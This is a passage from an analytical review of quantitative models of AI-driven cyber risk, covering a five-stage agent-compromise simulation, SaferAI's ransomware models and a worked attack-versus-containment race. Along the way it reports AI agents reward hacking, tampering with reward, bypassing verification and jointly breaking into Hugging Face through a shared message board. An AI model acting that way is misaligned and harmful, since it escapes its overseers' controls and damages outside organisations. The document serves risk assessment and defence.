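The equation for reward hacking has no term for controls, so layered controls leave that stage at 36%. Yet the paper lists evaluator separation and objective design as controls for this stage, and claims in its discussion that layered controls reduce risk "at every stage". Ozer and colleagues' recommendation to separate the visible score from hidden checks may well be good advice, but the simulation does not test it.

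### How errors at each stage compound

A small error in each stage becomes a large error in the product. If all five stages were equally likely, a result of 2.5% would correspond to a probability of about 0.48 at each, since

$$0.025^{1/5} \approx 0.48$$

Raising the probability of each stage to 0.58 gives 6.6%, and lowering each to 0.38 gives 0.8%. An expert would have little basis for choosing between 0.38, 0.48 and 0.58 for "usable access", but using 0.58 instead of 0.38 at all five stages makes the result about eight times larger.

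Errors in different directions partly cancel, so errors that share a cause are the most dangerous. *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes one example, the multiple-stage fallacy. Someone splits an event into many steps, slightly underestimates the probability of each, and arrives at a very small probability for the whole event, even though each estimate looked reasonable.

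Retries have a similar effect. The model gives the agent one try at each stage, but the agents at Hugging Face persisted through thousands of failed actions. If an agent had two independent tries at each of five stages, with a 0.48 chance of success on each try, its chance of passing each stage would rise to 0.73 and its chance of completing all five would rise from 2.5% to about 20%. In practice, a second try may fail for the same reason as the first, so 20% is probably too high for two tries. If the stage probabilities already include retries, they should rise with the time the agent has, but the model does not take time as an input.

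### One agent or a whole evaluation

The study models "a generic capable agent", so the natural reading of a run is one agent working on its own. OpenAI launched tens of thousands. If $n$ agents run independently and each causes an incident with probability $P$, the chance of at least one incident is

$$1 - (1-P)^n$$

With 100 agents, the probability of at least one incident is 92% under weak controls and 26% under layered ones. With 1,000 agents, it is almost 100% under weak controls and 95% under layered ones. Layered controls still reduce the risk per agent by 88%, but this makes little difference to an organisation that runs 1,000 agents and wants no incidents at all.

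The agents in July shared discoveries on their message board, so they were not independent. If "tens of thousands" of agents launched means at least 20,000, the roughly 700 attackers were at most 3.5% of them. This is close to the simulated 2.498%, but it doesn't confirm the simulation, which treats incidents as separate. In July, hundreds of agents joined a single attack that might not have happened without the shared board.

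Graber (2026), in *Mean field games as a tool for AI safety*, models that dependence and compares the model with METR's data on individual agents. A mean field game treats a large population as interchangeable decision-makers who respond to the population as a whole. Graber found that the share of agents on the board who took part in the attack stayed near 22% for 32 hours, then climbed to about 92%. The first version of the model reproduced how many agents joined and when the surge came, but not the long plateau, the share taking part after the surge or which agents attacked. Graber then added features to fix this, such as agents with different beliefs about the scorer, and concluded that public discoveries had led most of the agents to join.

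Ozer and colleagues' model doesn't include time or communication between agents. This makes it simpler to use but also harder to correct, because it makes no prediction about a plateau or a surge that the data could contradict.

### Screening inputs by correlation

In the first of two sensitivity tests, Ozer and colleagues looked for the inputs that distinguish runs with an incident from runs without one. They correlated each input with the outcome under weak controls, coding an incident as 1 and no incident as 0. They reversed the scale for controls so that a positive correlation always means more risk.

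| Input | Equations it enters | Correlation with an incident |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | 4 | 0.0884 |
| Monitoring weakness | 2 | 0.0343 |
| Credential weakness | 1 | 0.0216 |
| Reward pressure | 1 | 0.0213 |
| Task difficulty | 1 | 0.0165 |
| Isolation weakness | 1 | 0.0130 |
| Authorisation weakness | 1 | 0.0049 |

Capability has a stronger effect than a correlation of 0.09 would normally suggest, because correlations with rare outcomes are always small. Even if the incidents were exactly the 2.5% of runs with the most capable agents, the correlation would be only about 0.37 for a bell-shaped input. The unrounded correlation of 0.0884 implies that capability averaged about 0.71 in incident runs and 0.62 in the others, a difference of more than half a standard deviation.

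Capability ranks first largely because the modellers put it in four equations. Each correlation also depends on how widely they let the input vary. If they had fixed capability at 0.625, its correlation would be undefined and it would drop off the list, although a more capable agent would still be just as dangerous.

The lower ranks are also uncertain. With 100,000 runs, the 95% margin of error on a correlation is about ±0.006 from sampling noise alone. That is too wide to tell whether credential weakness or reward pressure ranks higher, or to distinguish the correlation for authorisation weakness from zero. The abstract lists authorisation among the weaknesses with the greatest influence on risk, although it ranked last of the seven inputs.

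Another table in the paper gives incident rates for combinations of capability and monitoring weakness, with each input split into five bands. Ozer and colleagues call the bands quintiles, which would put about 4,000 runs in each of the 25 cells. But where monitoring weakness is lowest, the rate falls from 3.39% in the second-highest capability band to 0.00% in the highest, which is practically impossible with that many runs. Bands of equal width fit the figures much better. The row for the lowest monitoring weakness would then contain only about 160 runs, and the 3.39% would be two incidents in 59 runs. That row has too few runs to support the paper's description of the table as a robustness check.

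### Changing every coefficient

In the second test, Ozer and colleagues varied the equations by multiplying each of the 16 intercepts and slopes by its own random factor between 0.75 and 1.25. They then simulated all four configurations again, with 10,000 runs each. They did this 300 times. In all 300 draws, layered controls had the lowest incident rate and weak controls had the highest.

This result follows from the five slopes on control weaknesses in the appendix, which are all positive and stay positive when multiplied by 0.75 or 1.25. A stronger control can therefore only lower the risk. The layered configuration has the strongest version of every control, so its true rate is the lowest for any coefficients the test could draw. Only random variation in the 10,000 runs could have produced another order. The 300 out of 300 result shows that the code follows the equations, but it adds no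 evidence that layered controls work in practice.

Testing the assumption would require a model in which a control can also do harm, and the equations have no term for this. In July the agents' message board ran on Artifactory, a package store that let them install software from inside their isolated environments. Artifactory made the isolation workable, but it also connected agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart.

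The signs of the coefficients don't determine whether monitoring alone or isolation alone reduces risk more, and the paper doesn't report how often monitoring reduced it more. With average inputs and one set of coefficients at the edges of the 25% range, isolation alone does better, leaving 54% of the weak-control risk compared with 61% for monitoring alone. Few random draws would land near that combination, but the number of the 300 draws in which monitoring did better would have been more informative than the count in the paper.

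The model's structure doesn't fix the size of the reduction either. From weak to layered controls, the reduction ranged from 73.9% to 98.3%, with a median of 87.3%, and 90% of the draws fell between 81.0% and 93.0%. The remaining risk varied by a factor of 15, from 1.7% to 26.1% of its level under weak controls. Part of this spread is noise, because 10,000 runs with layered controls produce only about 30 incidents. Even with the original coefficients, noise alone would put 90% of results between about 84% and 92%.

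The paper doesn't report how much the absolute rates varied. At average inputs, making every intercept 25% smaller in size and every slope 25% larger raises the weak-control rate from 2.1% to 20%. The opposite changes lower it to 0.05%. Independent random factors almost never produce either combination, but a modeller who is generally too cautious or too bold could make all 16 errors in the same direction.

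### Uncertainty outside the coefficients

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) divides this kind of uncertainty into parameter, model and completeness uncertainty. The coefficient test covers parameter uncertainty, which concerns the values of the numbers in a given model. It does not test whether the equations have the right form or whether the model omits ways for harm to occur.

Independence between inputs is one choice of form that matters. Jackson and colleagues observe that most current risk models assume it, although it is "rarely justified". Seven inputs form 21 pairs, and Ozer and colleagues draw all seven independently. They acknowledge that one misconfiguration could weaken isolation, credentials and monitoring together. Suppose that in a share $q$ of layered deployments, a common fault reduces all the controls to the weak level. The incident rate becomes

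$$(1-q) \times 0.301\% + q \times 2.498\%$$

If $q$ is one in six, the rate is 0.67% and the reduction is 73%, lower than in any of the 300 draws. A single plausible change to the structure can therefore affect the result more than random changes to all the coefficients.

Routes that the model omits are harder to deal with. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) warn in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* that AI systems can create paths to failure that are missing from standard event diagrams. For example, an agent might cause harm with access it already has, without escaping first. The five-stage chain gives such an incident a probability of zero, and changing its coefficients would not reveal the omission.

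Jackson and colleagues suggest using several models with different structures. If the same measure helps most in every model, that result is useful even when the size of the benefit varies. The 300 draws don't provide this kind of evidence, because they all share one structure and one set of signs.

### The comparison with reward-tampering trials

There is no real-world frequency to check the 2.498% against. As a limited plausibility check, Ozer and colleagues compare it with a 2024 experiment by Denison and colleagues, in which language models tampered with their own reward in 45 of 32,768 trials (0.137%). They conclude that the modelled range is "not obviously incompatible" with this rate, rather than off by orders of magnitude.

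The weak-control rate is 18 times the experimental rate, and the layered rate is about twice the experimental rate. More importantly, the simulated and experimental rates measure different events. The experiment measured reward tampering, which does not require an agent to escape containment, steal credentials or harm an outside organisation. The closest counterpart in the model is its first stage, which has a probability of 36% at average inputs, about 260 times the experimental rate. Ozer and colleagues do say that the settings are not equivalent and that they neither expect nor claim close agreement.

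Other experiments give very different rates for behaviour resembling the first stage. Graber cites one in which research agents hacked their reward on 30% of open-ended tasks without prompting, and another in which pairs of agents bypassed a verification step in 94% of trials when it conflicted with their reward. If we use each rate for the first stage and scale the weak-control result in proportion, we get roughly 0.01% with Denison's rate, 2.1% with 30% and 6.5% with 94%. The check can rule out very little, because someone could make the model fit an observed rate near any of these by choosing a suitable experiment.

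### What the study can be used for

Ozer and colleagues describe their results as a comparison of control designs and a guide to what researchers should measure next. They warn in the abstract, the method and the limitations that the model can't predict the chance of compromise for a particular deployment, so quoting 2.5% as the probability of another Hugging Face incident contradicts that warning.

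The study is more useful as a guide to measurement, because researchers can count the outcomes of some of its stages. Ozer and colleagues propose calibrating individual stages with experiments on test networks and with anonymised incident data. If each of five stages had a true success probability near 0.48, running 400 independent trials per stage (2,000 in total) would give a 95% interval of about 2.0% to 3.1% for the product of the five probabilities. The result would apply to the agent and network tested, and each stage would have to start from the situation that success at the previous stage produces.

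## SaferAI's risk models: combining incidents, benchmarks and expert judgement

Ozer and colleagues chose every number in their model themselves. SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, gets its numbers from records of past attacks and from experts who estimate how AI would change such attacks. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, December 2025) describes the general approach, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, December 2025) applies it to nine kinds of cyberattack.

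### From a scenario to a yearly loss

A scenario combines a type of attacker, a type of target and a method of attack. Murray and colleagues started with categories that allow 560 combinations. They narrowed these to nine by keeping those that were common in the past, plausible, and likely to change with AI. The nine range from phishing by amateurs to espionage by a leading state.

The example they document most fully is a ransomware gang of about ten people. The gang gets into small companies through flaws in internet-facing software, steals their data, encrypts the originals and demands money. The expected yearly loss, worldwide, is

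$$L = A \times N \times P \times D$$

where $A$ is the number of such gangs, $N$ is the number of attempts each makes per year, $P$ is the chance that an attempt succeeds and $D$ is the damage per success. The baseline, which assumes little or no help from AI, is 10 gangs, 200 attempts, a 6.4% chance of success and about $0.8 million in damage, or $102 million a year.

The 6.4% comes from multiplying stage probabilities, as in Ozer and colleagues' model, but here the stages are ATT&CK tactics. Murray and colleagues put the chance of gaining initial access at 60%, of running malicious code at 50% and of gaining higher privileges at 70%, with six more tactics between 65% and 90%. They left out tactics the gang can do without, such as keeping long-term access. The damage is $650,000 in recovery costs plus $165,000 in ransom, the latter based on 30% of victims paying an average of $550,000.

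### The number of gangs, worked through

Nobody has a list of ransomware gangs, so Murray and colleagues started with an estimate of all affiliates and narrowed it down. Affiliates are the groups that carry out attacks with software rented from a ransomware operator.

| Step | Assumption | Groups left |
|---|---|---|
| Affiliates of eight operators | Three operators with 150 each, five with 50 each | 700 |
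| Gangs of about ten people | About a third | 200 |
| Gangs that attack companies of this size | 40% | 80 |
| Gangs that both steal and encrypt data | 40% | 32 |
| Gangs that get in through software flaws | 29% | About 10 |

They gave this number a range of 1 to 40 by using lower and higher shares for the gangs' size, targets and methods. They kept the 700 affiliates fixed, although the same calculation puts the number of ransomware operators at about 80. If each of the 72 operators left out had ten affiliates, there would be 1,420 affiliates and about 20 gangs. With AI, the most likely number of gangs rises from 10 to 12, or to 18 for a much more capable AI. Counting more operators could therefore change the estimated loss more than AI does, though it wouldn't necessarily change the ratio between the losses with and without AI.

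The estimate of 200 attempts is a compromise between three figures: 150, based on how much work ten people can do; 350, based on historical records; and 400, based on how often a gang needs to be paid. The 350 assumes that ten people each carry out three or four successful attacks a year and that about 10% of attempts succeed. But most of the records behind it count victims per affiliate, and an affiliate is usually a group, not one person. LockBit, once the most active operator, had about 2,500 victims in four years and 190 affiliates, or roughly three victims per affiliate per year.

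The SaferAI calculation assumes 700 affiliates with about 3,000 people in total, or just over four each. At 3.5 successes a year per affiliate, a gang of ten people would have about eight successes a year and make about 80 attempts, not 350. The strongest evidence for 350 is that two convicted LockBit affiliates, each acting as an individual, carried out at least four and at least six attacks a year respectively. But prosecutors may be more likely to catch unusually active criminals.

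### Where incident reports enter

SaferAI uses accounts of real attacks to help choose the scenarios, set the baseline and estimate the damage. Murray and colleagues also considered using them to estimate the effect of AI, but decided that reports on AI-enabled incidents were too scarce and might not apply to newer models. Reports can still influence that estimate indirectly, because the experts receive them as background material.

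The damage figures depend heavily on surveys by the security company Sophos, which asked companies about their most significant ransomware attack. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that this may make the figures too high for a typical attack.

The baseline may also include some AI use. It assumes an AI that can't solve even the easiest benchmark task, but some of its data come from 2024 and 2025. By May 2024, GPT-4o could solve 12.5% of the tasks in Cybench, one of the study's two benchmarks. If attackers were already benefiting from AI in those years, the estimated effect of AI is too small.

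### From benchmark scores to estimates

Cybench contains 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and their difficulty is measured by the fastest human team's time. BountyBench uses real software flaws for which companies paid rewards. One of these benchmarks is the indicator for each factor in a scenario. The match is sometimes poor. For example, Cybench is the indicator for ransom negotiations because some of its puzzles involve encryption.

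Expert elicitation is a structured way of collecting judgements where data are missing. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. For each factor, the experts considered an AI that could solve every task up to a given difficulty. They estimated the most likely value of the factor, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. They then discussed their answers and estimated again. With ten factors and five difficulty levels, one scenario required 50 estimates from each expert per round.

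The human experts therefore worked only on the ransomware scenario involving small companies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered similar questions for all nine scenarios, playing the roles of five security specialists. Neither the experts nor Claude estimated the effect of AI on steps that already had at least an 85% chance of success.

The "state of the art" in these estimates dates from October 2025. For Cybench it was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which solved 55% of the tasks it attempted, and for BountyBench OpenAI's o3, which found 12.5% of the flaws. Murray and colleagues had to convert these scores into a "hardest task solved". On BountyBench, o3 solved the tasks they ranked 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41 in difficulty, counting from the easiest, and these ranks add up to 113. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and including 15 would exceed 113, so they treated o3 as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks, although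 it had actually solved only two of those, along with three much harder ones.

The conversion also seems to contain an error. The human experts had seen only five of the BountyBench tasks, so Murray and colleagues looked for the hardest of those five below rank 14. They used a task that they describe as rank 13, but their table gives it rank 16. Under their rule, they should have used the task at rank 3 for the human estimates for late-2025 AI, which would probably have lowered the estimated effect of AI.

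These scores are now more than a year old. The best Cybench score cited in the paper rose from 12.5% to 55% between May 2024 and autumn 2025. When Claude estimated the risk of attacks on large power companies, it reasoned that the AI of the time could not yet help much with sophisticated exploits. Since then, OpenAI's agents have broken into Hugging Face, and Google has described a criminal system that turns software patches into exploits without human involvement. The paper's "state of the art" estimates are therefore out of date. Its estimates for an AI that solves the hardest tasks are probably a better starting point for modellers, although neither benchmark can measure progress beyond a perfect score.

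### Combining the factors

A Bayesian network is a diagram in which arrows connect uncertain quantities. An arrow from X to Y means that the probabilities for Y depend on the value of X. In SaferAI's network, arrows lead from the benchmark scores to the factors and from the factors to the yearly loss. If $s_i$ is success at tactic $i$ and $B$ is the benchmark score, the chance that the whole attack succeeds is

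$$P = \prod_i P(s_i \mid s_{i-1}, B)$$

Experts estimate the chance of completing each tactic, assuming that the gang has completed the previous one and has an AI with score $B$. The model has no arrow from the chance of success to the number of gangs, though Murray and colleagues acknowledge that easier attacks might attract more attackers.

To calculate the total, SaferAI fitted a distribution to each expert's estimates. In each Monte Carlo run, the program picked one expert at random and drew every factor from that expert's distributions. This can give a different result from averaging the experts' answers at each step. Suppose one expert gives each of five steps a 40% chance of success and another gives each 60%. Their chances for the whole attack are 1.0% and 7.8%, which average 4.4%. Averaging at each step first would give 50% per step and 3.1% for the whole attack.

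### Results and their uncertainty

The most likely values for the ransomware scenario, with Claude's estimates for AI, change only moderately.

| Factor | Little or no AI | AI of late 2025 | AI that solves the hardest tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Chance of initial access | 60% | 66% | 77% |
| Chance of running malicious code | 50% | 61% | 60% |
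| Recovery cost | $650,000 | $703,000 | $761,000 |

The most likely yearly loss in the simulation with late-2025 AI is about $103 million. This isn't directly comparable with the $102 million baseline, so the similar figures don't show that AI has no effect. The baseline multiplies the most likely value of each factor, whereas the $103 million is the peak of a skewed simulated distribution, which is usually lower than such a product. Likewise, the simulated chance of success with AI peaks at 1.6%, below the baseline of 6.4%, but multiplying the most likely values with AI, as the baseline does, gives about 11%.

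The ransom figures are also defined differently. The baseline figure of $165,000 is an average over all victims, including those who don't pay, while the figure with AI, $627,000, appears to cover only victims who pay.

The uncertainty in the yearly loss is much larger than these changes. With late-2025 AI, the 90% range runs from $9 million to $1.7 billion, a factor of about 200. Experts disagreed most about quantities without an upper limit, such as the number of gangs and the damage. They also disagreed more when the benchmark task was harder. All four factors in the formula contribute about equally to the uncertainty, so better data on one factor would not narrow the range much.

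Late-2025 AI increased the expected loss in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all in phishing by amateurs. Murray and colleagues selected scenarios in which they expected AI to matter, so this proportion may not hold for cyberattacks in general. The main cause of the increase varied between scenarios, but it was never the number of attempts per attacker. In its explanations, Claude cited the extra risk of detection and a lack of infrastructure.

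In the other two scenarios, espionage by a leading state and ransomware against large companies, the expected loss fell. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to Claude's belief that the AI tools of the time would get in the way of skilled attackers, and partly to the ranges it gave. For quantities without an upper limit, they used a distribution with mean

$$\mu = \frac{a + 4m + b}{6}$$

where $a$ is the lowest value, $m$ the most likely and $b$ the highest. With invented values of 1, 10 and 100, the mean is 23.5. If an estimator keeps the 10 but lowers the highest value to 40, the mean drops to 13.5. The expected loss would fall by 43% even though the estimator had not changed its best guess.

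### Human and simulated experts

On the ransomware scenario, Claude's probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average and always within 15%. Its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower, and these differences compound when the estimates are multiplied together. If Claude's figures for gangs, attempts and damage were each 54% lower, its total would be about a tenth of the humans'. Murray and colleagues found gaps of more than a factor of ten in the estimated increase in risk.

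The comparison isn't quite like for like, because the two groups had seen different tasks. Claude's estimates for late-2025 AI correspond to a Cybench puzzle that took the fastest human team 43 minutes, while the humans' estimates correspond to one that took 11 minutes. The humans still predicted a larger effect.

Claude was also less consistent in that it sometimes predicted a smaller effect for an AI that could solve harder tasks, even though its instructions said that such an AI could solve all the easier ones too. In the table above, for example, the chance of running malicious code drops from 61% to 60%. The human experts made mistakes too. One gave a value with AI that was a third of the baseline, apparently because they overlooked the baseline, and another gave the same answer for every level of difficulty.

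Claude's estimates could be wrong even if they matched the humans' estimates, because nobody knows the true values. For the other eight scenarios, only one human expert checked Claude's estimates of AI's effect, and only for implausible values.

### From "AI was used" to "AI helped"

SaferAI needs expert judgement because incident reports do not measure uplift. People often infer uplift from them anyway, with an argument like this:

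1. The attackers used AI.
2. The attack succeeded.
3. Therefore, AI raised the attackers' chance of success.

Anthropic's report on GTG-1002 supports both premises but not the conclusion, which depends on what the same attackers would have achieved without AI. Murray and colleagues define the relevant quantity, which they call efficacy uplift, as

$$\frac{P(\text{success with AI})}{P(\text{success without AI})}$$

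A report on an AI-enabled attack can provide evidence only for the numerator of this fraction. Suppose that GTG-1002 breached four of its 30 targets.

| Breaches without AI | Success rate without AI | Efficacy uplift |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 30 | 6.7% | 2 |
| 4 of 30 | 13.3% | 1 |
| 6 of 30 | 20% | 0.67 |

All three rows are compatible with the report. AI can also do harm without raising the chance that an attack succeeds. If the group could have attacked only ten organisations without AI, at the same success rate, AI tripled the number of breaches while efficacy uplift stayed at 1. Murray and colleagues call an increase in the number of attacks volume uplift. A simulation needs separate parameters for volume uplift and efficacy uplift.

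Comparing published attacks with and without AI doesn't solve the problem, because the attackers may differ in skill. Suppose that skilled attackers succeed 20% of the time and unskilled ones 5%, and that AI changes neither rate. If 80% of AI users are skilled but only 20% of other attackers are, AI users will succeed 17% of the time and the others 8%, so AI will appear to more than double the chance of success.

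A controlled trial would avoid this. Researchers would randomly assign similar teams to work with or without AI, give them copies of the same network and the same time limit, and count the successes. An 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 10% to 20%, at the usual 5% significance level, would require about 200 independent attempts in each group. Murray and colleagues consider such trials the ideal evidence but note that they are expensive and, for state espionage, practically impossible. The results would also apply only to the AI systems tested.

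A cheaper alternative is to match campaigns, comparing attacks by the same group on similar targets before and after it adopted AI, provided that the records include failures. The manual and autonomous attacks in the DeepSeek campaign are too different to compare this way. A provider's ban could offer another comparison if the attackers carried on without AI and the victims' logs recorded what happened next. But the attackers might switch to another model, and defences may improve between the two periods.

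### The case for and against elicitation

Expert elicitation can cover things that no incident report records, such as failed attempts, attackers who never got started and AI systems that don't exist yet. It also shows the reasons for an estimate. In the ransomware study, some experts argued that AI would add few new gangs because the main obstacle was being accepted by a ransomware operator. LockBit, for example, had asked new affiliates for a deposit of one bitcoin. Others replied that newcomers could use old, freely available ransomware code. A modeller can turn this disagreement into two versions of the simulation, one in which AI removes the main obstacle and one in which it doesn't.

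The main objection is that the experts read the same reports. If a widely read report exaggerates what AI did, all nine may make the same error, and discussing their answers may bring them closer together without making them more accurate. The formula used earlier for targets with shared settings applies here as well. If the correlation between the experts' errors is 0.5, nine experts carry as much information as

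$$\frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.5} = 1.8$$

independent ones. The problem is probably worse for the five simulated specialists, because they are all the same model. Their closer agreement with one another is therefore weak evidence of accuracy.

Murray and colleagues tested whether an expert reviewer would accept estimates uncritically. They secretly replaced three of the 12 baseline probabilities, and the reasons given for them, with false ones, and he objected to all three. This is encouraging, but it involved one person, and an expert can spot a figure that contradicts common knowledge more easily than one that repeats a common mistake. A better test of shared errors would be to give an influential incident report to a random half of a group of experts who had not read it, then compare the two halves' estimates to measure the report's effect.

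### Using past cases to set the scale

In *Small models, big threats*, Puri (2026) uses historical cases to examine how much computing power an attacker would need to repeat a past campaign with small AI models. This doesn't require a comparison with attackers who lack AI. The study covers disinformation, targeted phishing, voice cloning and deepfakes, but not network intrusions.

Puri bases the scale of each campaign on a historical case. For disinformation, this is the automated campaign around the Brexit referendum, which consisted of roughly 50,000 to 100,000 posts. Puri divides the campaign into tasks, such as writing one post or generating one image, and measures the computing power each one needs on an Nvidia V100, an older data-centre chip. A Monte Carlo simulation varies details that the historical record leaves open, such as the length of a post. Ten V100s would be enough for every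 campaign studied, even at the highest estimates.

The calculation is easy to check because it uses physical quantities. If 100,000 posts average 50 tokens each, the campaign needs five million tokens. A chip that produces 50 tokens a second would take about 28 hours to generate them. The speed and post length here are invented, but anyone with the chip and the model could measure the real ones.

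The result shows that an attacker could afford the campaign, but it doesn't show whether the campaign would work. Puri acknowledges that small models may not yet be good enough for every task. The scale of past campaigns is also a questionable guide to future attacks, because earlier attackers chose it when content was more expensive to produce. An attacker with AI might write a hundred times as many posts.

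Puri's evidence of actual harm comes partly from trends, including a reported 1,265% increase in phishing between October 2022 and September 2023, when generative AI was spreading. Like the uplift argument, this evidence lacks a baseline, because nobody knows how much phishing would have increased without AI.

A modeller could apply the same approach to intrusions. The 17,600 recovered actions in the Hugging Face intrusion would require 35 million tokens at 2,000 tokens per action, or 880 million at 50,000. Both rates are assumptions. Even the higher total may be too low, since about 700 agents took part and many of the transcripts METR examined ran to millions of tokens. With a measured total, the modeller could estimate what the attack would cost and which attackers could afford it.

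## A worked simulation and its sensitivity analysis

It is hard to judge how much a speed or a count from an incident report matters until it is in a model with other inputs. A small model of a race is enough. Suppose an attacker needs $A$ actions to reach a goal and performs them at a mean speed of $r$ an hour. The time to goal is

$$T = \frac{A}{r}$$

The defender contains the attack $C$ hours after it starts, and the attacker wins if $T$ is less than $C$.

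### The inputs

| Input | Value | Label | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions needed, $A$ | 500–5,000 | Assumed | No report gives the number an attacker needs |
| Slowest speed, $r$ | 163 an hour | Inferred | Mean over the recovered actions in the Hugging Face intrusion |
| Fastest speed, $r$ | 7,200 an hour | Inferred | GTG-1002's peak of "multiple" requests a second, read as two |
| One range from 163 to 7,200 | | Assumed | Joins two sources that count different things |
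| Containment time, $C$ | 4 hours | Assumed | A guess at how long people take to notice, decide and act |

The range for speed needs its own label because the modeller chose to treat two different measures as the slow and fast ends of one scale. The slow end, 163, is a mean count of logged actions, while the fast end, 7,200, is a peak count of requests to a model. No report describes an attacker whose mean speed could lie anywhere between the two.

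Better software may not shorten the four hours by much, because human decisions and approvals typically take up most of the response time. Even the slowest language model tested in *Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Security Incident Analysis* (2026) analysed five minutes of logs in under two minutes.

### Break-even values

The attacker wins if $r$ exceeds $A/C$. With $A$ = 2,000 actions and $C$ = 4 hours, the break-even speed is 500 actions an hour. The Hugging Face mean is well below that and GTG-1002's peak is well above it, so the attacker loses at the first speed and wins at the second.

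Some of the uncertainty doesn't change who wins. At more than 1,250 actions an hour, the attacker wins even if the goal takes 5,000 actions. An attacker who needs fewer than 652 actions wins even at 163 an hour. For a goal that takes 2,000 actions, the break-even containment time is 12.3 hours against the slowest attacker and 17 minutes against the fastest.

The winner depends only on the ratio $rC/A$, so making both sides four times as fast does not change who wins, but speeding up only one side can. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) models the weaknesses open in a network and assumes that AI makes whichever side uses it four times as fast. When both sides use AI, the rate of successful exploits rises fourfold, from 2.06 to 8.24 per unit of time. When only the attacker uses it, the rate rises to 13.23, more than six times the original, because more weaknesses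 are open at any moment.

The real factors are unknown. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026), a review of the field, notes that there is no common measure of the pace of attack and defence. Hugging Face reported that language models cut one reconstruction of events from days to hours, but that was forensic work with no comparable human baseline.

### The chance that the attacker finishes first

Now let $A$ and $r$ vary independently, each with a log-uniform distribution, in which equal ratios have equal probability. On a log scale, the possible pairs fill a rectangle with sides

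$$\ln\frac{5{,}000}{500} = 2.303 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \ln\frac{7{,}200}{163} = 3.788$$

and an area of 8.722. The defender wins where $r$ is below $A/4$, which is a triangle in one corner. At 5,000 actions, the defender wins at speeds from 163 to 1,250, so one side of the triangle has length $\ln(1{,}250/163) = 2.037$. The boundary runs at 45 degrees, so the other side has the same length. The attacker's chance of winning is therefore

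$$1 - \frac{2.037^2/2}{8.722} \approx 0.762$$

A Monte Carlo simulation with 100,000 runs would usually give a result within 0.003 of this value. The choice of distribution affects the result far more than this sampling error does. With a uniform distribution instead, the attacker wins 93% of the time.

### Changing one input at a time

A one-at-a-time test moves one input across its range while the others stay at central values. The central values here are the log-scale midpoints, 1,581 actions and 1,083 actions an hour, which give a time to goal of 88 minutes. Changing only the speed gives times from 13 minutes to 9.7 hours, and changing only the number of actions gives times from 28 minutes to 4.6 hours, so either input can reverse the result by itself.

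The test is easy to run and explain, but it never sets two inputs to extreme values at once. An attacker who needs 5,000 actions and performs 163 an hour takes 31 hours, over three times the longest time in the test. How much one input appears to matter also depends on the values the modeller chooses for the others. The number of actions determines who wins at 500 actions an hour but has no effect on who wins at 2,000.

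### Dividing up the variance

Variance-based analysis avoids this by varying all the inputs together. Its usual measure is the Sobol index, after the mathematician Ilya Sobol. For an output $Y$ and an input $X_i$, the first-order index is

$$S_i = \frac{\operatorname{Var}\left(E[Y \mid X_i]\right)}{\operatorname{Var}(Y)}$$

The first-order Sobol index of an input $X_i$ is the share of the output's variance that $X_i$ explains alone. To compute it, we average the output over all the other inputs at each value of $X_i$, then divide the variance of those averages by the output's total variance. Any share left after summing the indices of all the inputs comes from interactions, where the effect of one input depends on another.

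The log of the time to goal is simply $\ln A - \ln r$, so there are no interactions. A uniform distribution of width $w$ has variance $w^2/12$, and the twelfths cancel:

$$S_r = \frac{3.788^2}{3.788^2 + 2.303^2} \approx 0.73$$

Speed accounts for 73% of the variance and the number of actions for 27%. These shares change if the modeller measures the outcome in hours or by who wins.

| Output | Speed alone | Number of actions alone | Interaction |
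|---|---|---|---|
| Log of time to goal | 73% | 27% | 0% |
| Time to goal in hours | 55% | 23% | 22% |
| Who wins | 46% | 16% | 38% |

Speed explains the largest share of the variance in every row, but its share is 73% only in the first. The last row is the relevant one for a decision about the four-hour target, and there more than a third of the variance cannot be attributed to either input alone.

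These figures also assume that $A$ and $r$ are independent, but a fast attacker may be careless and need more actions. If $A$ rose in exact proportion to $r$, the time to goal would not depend on speed.

### When a wide range comes from a bad source

Before the correction, Anthropic's web summary gave GTG-1002's rate as "thousands of requests per second". Suppose a modeller copied the uncorrected sentence and used 1,000 a second, or 3.6 million an hour, as the upper limit. The log width of the speed range grows from 3.79 to 10.00, and speed's share of the variance in the log of time to goal becomes

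$$\frac{10.00^2}{10.00^2 + 2.30^2} \approx 0.95$$

The attackers haven't changed, but a modeller who used Sobol indices to decide what to research next would spend nearly the whole budget on attack speed, although rereading one web page would solve the problem. The attacker already wins at every speed above 1,250 an hour, so the added speeds don't affect who wins at any given $A$. But the overall chance of an attacker victory rises from 76% to 91%, because 62% of the draws now come from speeds above 7,200.

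Conversely, a narrow range can make an input look less important than it is. The simulation fixes containment time at four hours, so its sensitivity index is zero, even though it is the input the defender can most influence. Containing attacks within one hour lowers the attacker's chance of success to 40%, and taking 12 hours raises it to 95%.

Rerunning the model with one source removed at a time shows how each affects the result. With only the Hugging Face speeds, from the overall mean of 163 to the busiest day's 320, the attacker wins 26% of the time. With only GTG-1002's peak of two to nine requests a second, the attacker always wins. The 76% therefore depends mostly on how the modeller combined the two sources. If GTG-1002 had divided its 7,200 requests an hour equally among ten targets, the upper limit for one victim would be 720 an hour, and the attacker would win 44% of the time.

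### Changing the structure

All these tests keep the equation $T = A/r$. Similarly, the coefficient test by Ozer and colleagues changed only the numbers in their equations. A structural test instead changes what the model contains.

Human approvals add time that does not depend on speed. If $k$ approvals take $w$ hours each, then

$$T = \frac{A}{r} + kw$$

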